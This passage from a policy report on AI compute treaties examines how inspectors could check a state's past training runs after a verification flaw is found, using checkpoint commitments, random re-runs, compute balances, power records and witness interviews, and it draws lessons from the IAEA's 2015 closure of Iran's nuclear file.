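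Lodging commitments before a run starts makes forgery harder still. State A then commits to the data and settings before it knows what parameters the run will produce, so it cannot later choose data to fit the parameters it wants to explain. Shavit could not see an obvious way to extend this to some forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data as it goes. State A could at least lodge a commitment to each batch when the model produces it.

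A timely commitment can still belong to a false record, which is why inspectors also have to re-run parts of it.

### Why records assembled afterwards are weak evidence

Suppose State A lodged no commitments outside its chips, but now produces a full set of checkpoints, data and code for a harmless model it says it trained in month 7. Even if every segment re-runs perfectly, this proves very little, because re-running shows that a computation is genuine but not when it happened, and State A might have trained the model last month.

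A state that assembles its record after the flaw is public also knows which months are in doubt and which rule it needs to show it followed. It can take its time, choose the version that looks best and leave out whatever doesn't fit. A state that lodged commitments at the time had to decide what to record before it knew which months or rules would matter.

Checking the records for signs of fabrication is unlikely to help much. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) simulated cheaters who skipped part of a training run and filled the gap with statistics based on the part they had done. It then tested three statistical detectors. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

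Testing the finished model also has limits. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such tests cannot reliably show whether a model learned from a particular record, and concludes that trainers should commit to their data in advance.

Late records are still worth collecting. They are more credible when they match something State A could not have altered, such as a copy of a model that a foreign customer received at the time.

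### How many segments to check

Inspectors don't need to repeat a whole run. If a share p of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − p, and k of them are all honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of segments that are false | Segments checked | Chance of finding at least one |
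|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 2.6% | 114 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the archive. If 1% of segments are false, 299 checks are about as likely to find a false one among a million segments as among ten thousand.

The 2.6% row applies to the invented case, because a forbidden run would take up about 2.6% of State A's total computation. If State A accounted for that computation with made-up lawful jobs, about 2.6% of its declared work would be false. With segments of equal size, 114 checks would probably expose the false declaration.

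The formula assumes that every false segment fails when inspectors re-run it. If only half of them fail, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299 to detect a 1% share of false segments with the same confidence.

It also assumes that State A can't predict which segments will be chosen. Nguyen and colleagues warn against announcing the chosen segments gradually while training continues, because once the last one is announced, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest. This matters less after an invalidation if State A lodged its commitments years earlier. The two states could draw the segments using the same kind of joint random number as the network tap.

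Random checks are poor at finding a single false segment. If one of a run's 2,160 segments is false, checking 299 at random finds it only about 14% of the time. That is tolerable for a limit on computation, since hiding a forbidden run takes many false segments. It is a serious weakness if the agreement also restricts what a model may learn, because one altered segment could break that rule.

A similar problem arises when someone joins the records of two different jobs, because only the segment at the join is false. Baker and colleagues suggest covering every segment with tests that need less computation, such as checking whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it should have seen just before. They add that these methods have had only limited testing.

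### Tests of re-running so far

The experiments in *SciCheck* support the formula, at least against simple forgeries. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks and re-ran ten segments of each run. When 10% of a run was fabricated, the formula predicts that 35% of forged runs would pass, and 31–47% did, depending on the network. When 30% was fabricated, 2–4% passed, and at 50% none did. The check rejected about 3% of honest runs for one of the three kinds of network and none for the other two. However, the researchers drew the segments in advance and did not implement the commitments, which their design would record on a public ledger after each pass through the data. They also did not test records forged to survive re-running.

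*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a training run while it is happening. After every step, the software computes a fingerprint from a compressed version of the parameters to save time, and it immediately repeats about 1% of the steps. It caught nearly every attempt to add, swap or remove training data on a scale that earlier research found could corrupt a model.

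This method is weak for a treaty because the program that signs the record runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma want to make published research easier to trust, and they assume that the trainer can't break this program, which relies on scrambled code for protection. A state's security agencies might break it, and the record would then fail in the same way as the attestations did. The software also discards its copies of the model after checking them, so State A would have nothing to re-run unless it had saved checkpoints separately.

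*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that different chips give slightly different results. Its system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model a little further). The company submits commitments to its checkpoints, and a committee re-runs randomly selected training segments on its own hardware.

None of the systems has been near the size of a leading model:

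| System | Largest test | Cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps (Cankaya and colleagues) | A software simulation at 39 megabits a second | Disks for a year's traffic would cost under 1% of the data centre | No other way to get data out of the building |
| *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters on two chips | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The signing program on the trainer's machine |
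| *SciCheck* (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining the model | An honest verifier and a working ledger |
| *OVIG* (Su and colleagues) | A 4-billion-parameter model, with about 25 million parameters trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computation when the committee re-runs 5% of the segments | An honest majority on the committee |

*SciCheck* requires so much computation because the verifier trains a complete reference model for comparison. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The simulated network tap would have to run about 8,000 times faster to handle the traffic its designers expect from 100,000 chips, though they note commercial network hardware already runs at such speeds.

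Two rival states would find it hard to set up a committee like *OVIG*'s. If each appoints half the members, there may be no majority that both regard as honest.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two chips may use different orders, and the same chip may change its order from one run to the next. The differences grow as training continues, which is a good reason to re-run short segments.

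One remedy is to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues think it is feasible to reproduce a finished model's answers exactly if the state records its random numbers and how it grouped the questions, and both sides round in the same way. Training is harder to repeat exactly, but they note that Google trained its first Gemini models on equipment designed to give repeatable results.

Exact repetition may also require the original chip model and software, so the parties should keep some old chips, even flawed ones. A flaw that lets someone forge a signature does not necessarily affect the chip's arithmetic. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that inspectors could re-run work on a chip they don't trust if they control all its inputs and outputs.

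The other remedy is to allow for small differences. Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of chip and measured how much the calculated parameter changes differed. They set the limit at three times the range they observed and treated anything beyond it as cheating. In their tests, this caught every attack in the segments that the committee re-ran, even with 2,000 training steps between checkpoints. At that spacing, a simpler comparison based on proof-of-learning missed every attempt to manipulate the 4-billion-parameter model's answers.

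An allowance like this will sometimes reject honest work. When the researchers reused a limit under new conditions, it usually rejected at most 0.1% of honest segments, and 1.1% in the worst case. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest state that faces 299 checks would have a 26% chance of failing at least one, and with 3,200 checks the chance would be 96%.

One failed segment does not prove a breach, because honest work can also fail a check. Inspectors should repeat the segment on different hardware and compare the total number of failures with the number expected from honest work. If honest work fails 0.1% of checks, about three failures in 3,200 would be expected.

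### What it costs to keep the checkpoints

Leading models are large, so storing their checkpoints for years might sound impractical. A rough calculation for a model with a trillion parameters suggests otherwise. It assumes:

- 12 bytes per parameter, made up of 4 for the parameter and 8 for two running averages, so each checkpoint takes 12 terabytes;
- a lawful 90-day run on 20,000 of State A's chips, or about 6 × 10^25 operations;
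- disks at €500 for 28 terabytes, the early 2026 price that Cankaya and colleagues use;
- a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips of the same speed.

| Time between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Price of the disks | Time to re-run 299 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12,960 | 156 petabytes | €2.8 million | 42 days |
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 26 petabytes | €460,000 | 249 days |
| 1 day | 90 | 1.1 petabytes | €20,000 | About 5 years for all 90 |

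Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but makes re-running slower, because each segment is longer. With daily checkpoints there are only 90 segments, so inspectors would have to repeat the entire run to reach the same confidence. Hourly checkpoints look like a reasonable compromise. The 114 checks needed to find a 2.6% false share would take about 95 days, which fits within a one-year grace period.

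If State A used all its chips for runs like this, it would complete about 60 in 36 months. The disks for hourly checkpoints would cost about €28 million, or roughly 1% of the price of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. Servers, electricity and backup copies would raise the cost, perhaps several times over. The training data is small compared with the checkpoints, since ten trillion words or word fragments at 4 bytes each take 40 terabytes.

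Customers' conversations take more space. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips that only answered questions would send out 1,260 petabytes a year, and that storing it would take €22.5 million of disks. They deliberately assumed a very wasteful format and think better storage could cut this by several orders of magnitude.

Recording fine-tuning takes less storage because only some of the parameters change. In *OVIG*'s storage test, saving every step of a million-step run would have taken 90.6 tebibytes, but saving every 2,000th step took 46.5 gibibytes. The test used a simple training method with no running averages to store.

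### How long to keep them

The files must still exist when a hidden flaw in the verification evidence is discovered. In the hypothetical case, most of the record would have been lost if a rule had let State A delete the files after one year.

After each pass through the data, *SciCheck* deletes the segments that the verifier didn't choose. It calculates that this would cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Deleting them would be a mistake in an AI agreement, because if the parties later found a flaw in the checking, they couldn't go back and check the deleted segments.

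A better way to save space is to thin out the archive as it ages. State A might keep hourly checkpoints for five years and daily ones for another five. The older record would take 1/24 of the space, but each check would take 24 times as much computation. The commitments are small enough for everyone to keep permanently.

Long-term storage may also deter cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs securely so that verifiers can examine them again when their methods improve. A state that knows today's checks are weak would still have to worry that better ones could expose its cheating in five years.

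### Keeping the archive secret

A checkpoint from late in a run is almost the finished model, so anyone who stole a copy would have most of what State A spent 90 days making. State A will therefore want to keep the archive and give State B only the commitments.

Even a fingerprint can leak information if the original file is short. Someone who suspects a message contains only one word can compute the fingerprint of every word in the dictionary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten words or word fragments in each message, or computing one fingerprint for many messages together. Checkpoints are far too large to guess this way.

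The files are most exposed during the checks. *OVIG* offers no privacy then, because the committee sees the data it re-runs. If the checks ran on a trusted cluster, inspectors would learn only whether each one passed, but State A would have to believe that the cluster is secure.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for such a cluster. State A could prove a statement about its files without showing them to State B, and State B would not have to repeat the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from ones that take less computation and certify only some property of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes the second approach, with a proof that a model achieves a claimed score on chosen text. Such a proof would not help check compliance with a limit on computation, because the score doesn't show how many operations the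 training took.

Proving every training step is slow. Akgül and colleagues needed 17 to 31 seconds per step to prove fine-tuning that changed only a small add-on to a model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 19 to 36 days, although checking the final proof took under 0.2 seconds. Like any other late record, a proof that State A makes afterwards also doesn't show when the computation happened, even though it shows that the computation is valid.

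### Why re-running cannot find undeclared work

Inspectors can only choose segments from jobs that State A has declared. If State A did not declare a forbidden run, inspectors cannot select any of its segments, and all 299 checks will pass however carefully they are done. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate tasks.

The 114 checks in the earlier example work only if State A has to account for nearly all its chip use, because it would then have to cover the forbidden run with false jobs, which inspectors could find. If the declared jobs add up to only 90% of what the chips could have done, the missing 10% is enough for almost four forbidden runs, and State A doesn't need to falsify anything.

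State A could also overstate how much computation a lawful job needed and use the difference for a hidden one. Inspectors should therefore compare the result of each re-run segment with the saved checkpoint and also work out how many operations the segment takes.

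## Deciding whether the rebuilt evidence is enough

Once State A has filed everything it can find about the 36 months, the technical body has to decide whether the evidence is enough. It can do this by estimating the largest run that State A could have carried out in the part of its record that nobody can explain. The evidence is enough when that run is below the limit. The volume of documents is a poor guide, since Iraq's 12,000 pages left the main questions open.

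### The compute balance

A compute balance compares the computation State A's chips could have done with the computation it can account for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a formula for auditing a cloud company's customers, and it also works for a whole state:

operations = peak speed × average use × seconds × number of chips

For the invented case, the balance goes like this:

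1. State A's capacity over 36 months, as calculated earlier, is about 3.8 × 10^27 operations.
2. Suppose that re-run training, customer records and other checks explain 97% of this.
3. The other 3% is about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.
4. The limit is 10^26, so a forbidden run would still fit.

State A therefore has to explain at least 97.4% of its capacity, before any allowance for measurement error. Work should count as explained only if inspectors have checked it and the explanation makes sense. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious, for example, of an AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

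### What a 2% error does

Inspectors can count chips and hours fairly accurately. It is much harder to establish how fast the chips ran on average, because a chip may run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the work. Speed varies even within a steady job, and Baker and colleagues mention that throughput changed by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

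If State A's true capacity could be 2% higher than the estimate, the difference would be 7.6 × 10^25 operations, about three-quarters of a forbidden run. State A would then have to explain 99.4% of the estimate instead of 97.4%.

The figure for explained work has an error too. If both figures could be 2% off in the direction that hides a run, the combined error is about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and State A couldn't rule out a forbidden run even by explaining every job. Errors with unrelated causes would partly cancel, but the combined error would still be about 2.8%, slightly more than one forbidden run would use.

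Inspectors can work out how many operations a declared job needed, but they also have to estimate how many chip-hours it took, which depends on how efficiently it ran. Baker and colleagues describe the option of assuming the state ran the job efficiently, so that a cheater can't claim extra hours. But if inspectors assume State A used 50% of its chips' capacity and it really averaged 40%, they will credit it with only 80% of the chip-hours it used, and the other 20% would look like hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping states reach the assumed efficiency, but that can't help with a job that already ran in month 7.

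### Limits on concentrated use

The technical body may therefore be unable to establish a single upper limit on all of State A's unexplained computation. It could still ask whether State A had enough unexplained computation in one place, or within a limited time, to complete a forbidden run. Suppose State A's chips are in ten data centres of 10,000 chips each.

| Forbidden run to rule out | Computation available | Share State A must explain | Share with a 2% error in capacity |
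|---|---|---|---|
| Across all ten sites, over 36 months | 3.8 × 10^27 | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Across all ten sites, within 12 months | 1.3 × 10^27 | 92% | 94% |
| At one site, over 36 months | 3.8 × 10^26 | 74% | 76% |
| At one site, within 12 months | 1.3 × 10^26 | 21% | 23% |

State A would have to explain the required share of work at every site, or in every 12-month period, not just on average. Explaining 76% of the work at each site seems achievable, but explaining 99.4% of all work probably isn't.

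However, the easier questions leave out some ways of cheating. Several sites can train one model together by exchanging data over a network. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run this way, and that a state breaking an agreement would have reason to spread the work out. An answer about single sites is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the sites did not train together.

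Old network equipment might provide some of that evidence. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips so they can carry a model's text answers but not the much larger flow of data that training needs. If inspectors can confirm that State A's sites had such limits throughout the 36 months, they can conclude that efficient joint training would have been very difficult.

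The 12-month cut-off also needs a justification. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a three-year run may be obsolete before it finishes. This makes slow runs less attractive, but they are still possible and the agreement still bans them. The technical body should therefore report exactly what it has ruled out, such as "no single site could have completed a forbidden run within 12 months", rather than simply report that State A complied.

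### How much power records can show

Electricity use is an imperfect check on the balance. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies with the type of number the chip is processing and even with the number's value. A state could run its declared work on data that needs little energy and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tried this on Nvidia A100 chips. Their results give the hidden computation that a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed:

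| What the verifier knows | Hidden computation it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | At least 41%, and at most 116% |
| The same, plus the chip's clock speed and a re-run of the declared work | At most 34% |
| The same, with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power | At most 5.9% |

The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

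At full speed, State A's chips could do about 9.5 × 10^27 operations in 36 months. If 5.9% of that could be hidden work, it would be enough for more than five forbidden runs. This is only a rough comparison, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips and give no figure for a whole data centre. They also write that no verifier can yet observe clock speed in the way the lower figures require. To use those figures for the affected period, somebody would have had to record the clock speed at the time.

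Power records may be better at showing what kind of work a chip did. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current for 23.4 hours. A model fitted only to idle time and inference (answering users' requests) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways.

This test could help with a site that State A declared was used only to serve customers. It would help less at a site where State A also trained lawful models, since the test treated all training as forbidden. It also needs detailed recordings and a good sample of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time. A monthly electricity bill would not be detailed enough, though it could show that a site used far more power than its declared jobs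 needed.

### Other physical and human evidence

Power records are more useful in combination with other sources, some of which are likely to last for years.

| Source | What it can add about the past | Will it survive? | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and meter readings | Roughly how busy a site was | Probably, if the supplier kept copies | The state controls the supplier or the meter |
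| Chip purchases and counts | The most computation the state could have done | Yes, and inspectors can recount the chips | The state moved or scrapped chips during the period |
| Cloud bills and allocation logs | Who used which chips, and for how long | Often, and customers may have copies | The bills came from the flawed job logs |
| Network traffic | Whether sites exchanged enough data to train together | Only if someone recorded and kept it | The recorder contains the flawed component |
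| Staff interviews | Whether the rebuilt job schedule matches people's memories | Partly, but memories fade | The staff refreshed their memories from the flawed logs |
| Whistleblowers | Direct evidence of a hidden run | Yes, as long as witnesses are willing to talk | A reward encourages false claims |

Chip counts determine the capacity side of the balance, and they are also needed because none of the other calculations covers a hidden data centre. Cankaya and colleagues describe their network records as raw evidence of how a site used its chips, but say that finding undeclared chips is entirely outside their method's scope.

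Bills can help inspectors reconstruct customers' use, particularly when a customer abroad has a matching copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that a customer could split its work among several cloud companies, so auditors should combine those companies' records before totaling the customer's use.

People may be the best source on whether State A exploited the flaw. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would involve fewer people, and AI that automates engineering could reduce the number further. But defeating the chips would probably also have required specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 of these specialists, including graduate students. A verifier might therefore be able to speak to most of the people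 who could have done it.

Interviewers could show former staff the part of the rebuilt schedule they worked on and ask whether it matches what they remember. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees visit an office secured by the verifier, with every visit lasting the same length of time so that nobody can tell who reported something. They also suggest paying rewards only for allegations that others can confirm.

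### Checking that the sources are independent

A record is independent of the flaw if someone who exploited the flaw could not also have changed the record. To test this, inspectors can trace each record to the device or person that produced it. They should check who controlled that source, which component signed the record and where the record's date came from. An electricity company's own meter readings would pass if State A did not control the company, but a data centre's power report might fail if software on the flawed chips compiled it.

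Sources can also depend on each other. In the earlier example, a clean result from staff interviews lowered the chance of a breach from 10% to 4.5%. An equally strong and independent result from power records would lower it to about 2%. If the engineers had prepared for their interviews by reading the power records, the second result would add almost nothing.

Investigators can test the rebuilt records against known events. If a storm cut power to a site for six hours in month 12, the electricity bills, network traffic and customer complaints should all show it. If two records give the same wrong day for the power cut, one probably copied the other, or both used the same faulty clock. Perfect agreement between records can also be suspicious, because separate instruments normally differ slightly.

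### Selective records and shifting demands

State A will naturally want to file its best records first. Suppose it explains 95% of its computation. If the unexplained 5% is spread evenly over ten equal sites, each site has room for only about a fifth of a forbidden run. If it is all at one site, half of that site's computation is unexplained, which leaves room for nearly two forbidden runs. The technical body should therefore calculate a balance for each site and choose for itself which months to examine closely.

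State B can also misuse the process by asking for more each time State A answers. It might accept 76% per site at first, then demand 90% once State A reaches that level. To prevent this, the technical body should set the question, the required share and the allowance for error before it opens the files. It should then publish a list of what remains unexplained and remove items as State A explains them.

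Asking again after an answer fails a check is legitimate, however, and is different from raising the standard. Iran told the IAEA that it had developed a fast type of detonator to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it listed five such accidents. The IAEA found that the accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator work and were unrelated to it. Iran listed six more in 2015, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. The technical body should allow a new demand only if it can point to the answer or document that prompted the demand.

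### Three possible findings

At the end of the review, the technical body could make one of three findings:

| Finding | What the evidence must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance restored | No forbidden run would fit in the unexplained part, even after allowing for error | State A can cite the period as compliant |
| Breach found | State A did a particular forbidden run | Penalties, if the evidence meets the standard of proof for them |
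| Closed with stated gaps | State A has produced what still exists, but a forbidden run would still fit | No penalty for a forbidden run, no credit for past compliance, and closer monitoring |

A large unexplained remainder can't by itself justify a finding of breach, because it shows only that State A could have carried out a forbidden run. The technical body would need evidence of the run itself, such as the model, its logs or consistent accounts from several witnesses.

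In the invented case, "closed with stated gaps" is the most likely result for an honest state, since almost nobody could explain 99.4% of three years' computing. The wording then matters a good deal. A useful finding might read:

State A has explained 95% of its computation. The remaining 5% would be enough for nearly two forbidden runs if State A had combined it across all ten sites, although no single site had enough for one. The inspectors found no sign that the sites trained a model together, but no network records survive for months 1 to 9.

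A later reader would know from this what to look for, and State B would know what to guard against. For instance, State B could look for a model that several sites might have trained together in the first nine months.

The technical body should not treat a gap in the evidence as resolved merely because State A has stopped sending documents. If State A destroyed records it had to keep, the body should state in its finding which questions nobody can answer as a result.

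### How the IAEA closed Iran's file in 2015

The IAEA faced a similar decision about Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. In November 2011 it set out its concerns in 12 areas, including detonators, computer modelling and fitting a warhead to a missile. In July 2015 the IAEA and Iran agreed on a road-map. Iran had to send its explanations by 15 August, the IAEA had to reply with questions within a month, and all meetings and visits had to finish by 15 October. The IAEA's final report was due by 15 December.

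Iran answered the IAEA's questions on schedule, but several answers were poor. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Iran denied that a coordinated programme had ever existed, and declined to discuss some of its modelling because it had conventional military uses.

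The worst gap concerned a building at the Parchin military complex. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosives tests there in 2000. It first asked for access to the location in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

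When the head of the IAEA visited in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but samples contained none of the traces that long-term storage should have left. The IAEA concluded that Iran's activities had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

The uranium accounts had the same weakness as a compute balance. In 2011 inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in the records of old laboratory experiments. The IAEA reassessed the discrepancy in 2014 and judged it to be within the uncertainty of the accounts and measurements. Member states had also reported that the weapons programme had access to kilograms of uranium metal. The IAEA judged that any such quantity would also have been within the uncertainty, so the accounts could not show whether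 the programme had the material.

The IAEA Board closed the matter on 15 December 2015. Its resolution noted that both sides had carried out the road-map on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board's stated reason was therefore that both sides had completed the agreed steps, not that Iran had answered the questions.

The Board also had a political reason to close the file. Iran and six world powers had concluded the nuclear deal that July, and the resolution's preamble, reproduced in USIP's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work*, welcomed it. US Secretary of State Kerry (2015), in *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, said the Board could now focus on implementing the deal. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, objected that Iran's cooperation was "certainly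 not sufficient" to close the file, according to Murphy and Nasralla (2015), in *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*.

The closure was defensible as a bargain, since the deal banned any return to weapons work and gave inspectors stronger tools to detect it. But people can easily mistake a decision to stop investigating for a finding of compliance. In an AI agreement, a political council could decide to close an investigation, but it should have to attach the technical body's list of gaps, without the power to edit it.

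### What happened after the closure

By 2019 the IAEA had new questions about possible undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors visited Turquzabad that year and Varamin and Marivan in 2020. They found man-made uranium particles at all three sites, according to the IAEA (2025). A fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had undergone extensive sanitisation. The 2015 assessment had already identified Marivan as the place where Iran reportedly conducted a large explosives experiment in 2003.

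As Rauf explains, the samples indicated that material and equipment from the old programme had been at the sites. Inspectors thought Iran might have moved some of it to an unknown location, and they did not find Iran's explanations technically credible.

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a new assessment of the "past and present outstanding issues", a phrase also used in the title of the 2015 road-map. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) describes the request and provides the assessment. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the report connected the four sites and missing nuclear material with each other for the first time. Iran replied that its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or a malicious act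 had contaminated the sites.

The Board's non-compliance finding of June 2025 concerned Iran's poor cooperation since 2019, not the weapons work before 2003.

### What a reopening clause should say

The Iran case suggests several terms for an AI agreement. A clause might read:

> The technical body shall reopen a finding about an affected period if it receives evidence that it did not have at closure and that, if genuine, could change the finding. Any party may submit such evidence, including the party the finding concerns. The inquiry shall cover only the sites, months and questions to which the evidence relates. The parties shall discuss the evidence in confidence for the first 60 days. Their duties to keep listed records, answer questions and give access continue after closure. A party that refuses to cooperate breaches the agreement, whatever the inquiry finds about the earlier period.

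Requiring new evidence keeps State A from having to argue the same case every year. A leaked model, a credible whistleblower or a better test applied to stored checkpoints might qualify as new evidence, but a change of government in State B or a fresh reading of old files would not.

State A can use the clause too. If it later finds an archive whose commitments reached State B in month 7, it can ask the technical body to remove that month from the list of gaps.

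The clause has no time limit because evidence can appear very late. The IAEA raised its new questions roughly 16 years after Iran's coordinated programme ended, so a ten-year limit would have prevented the inquiry. Having no limit leaves State A with some lasting uncertainty, so the clause confines a new inquiry to what the new evidence concerns. State A's existing approvals should also continue until the technical body changes its finding.

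The confidential period is based on experience with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that states should raise compliance concerns early and, where possible, in private, because governments become less willing to change their positions once a dispute is public. Sixty days gives State A time to explain a suspicious record before its government has to defend it in public, but is too short for either side to use confidentiality to avoid the issue.

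The continuing duties are probably the most important part. The 2015 resolution closed the Board's consideration of Iran's past activities but reaffirmed that Iran had to cooperate with inspectors. In 2019 the IAEA could therefore base its questions on Iran's safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, without first persuading the Board to undo the closure. If an AI agreement let State A delete its archives and turn inspectors away once the file was closed, the right to reopen it would be of little use.
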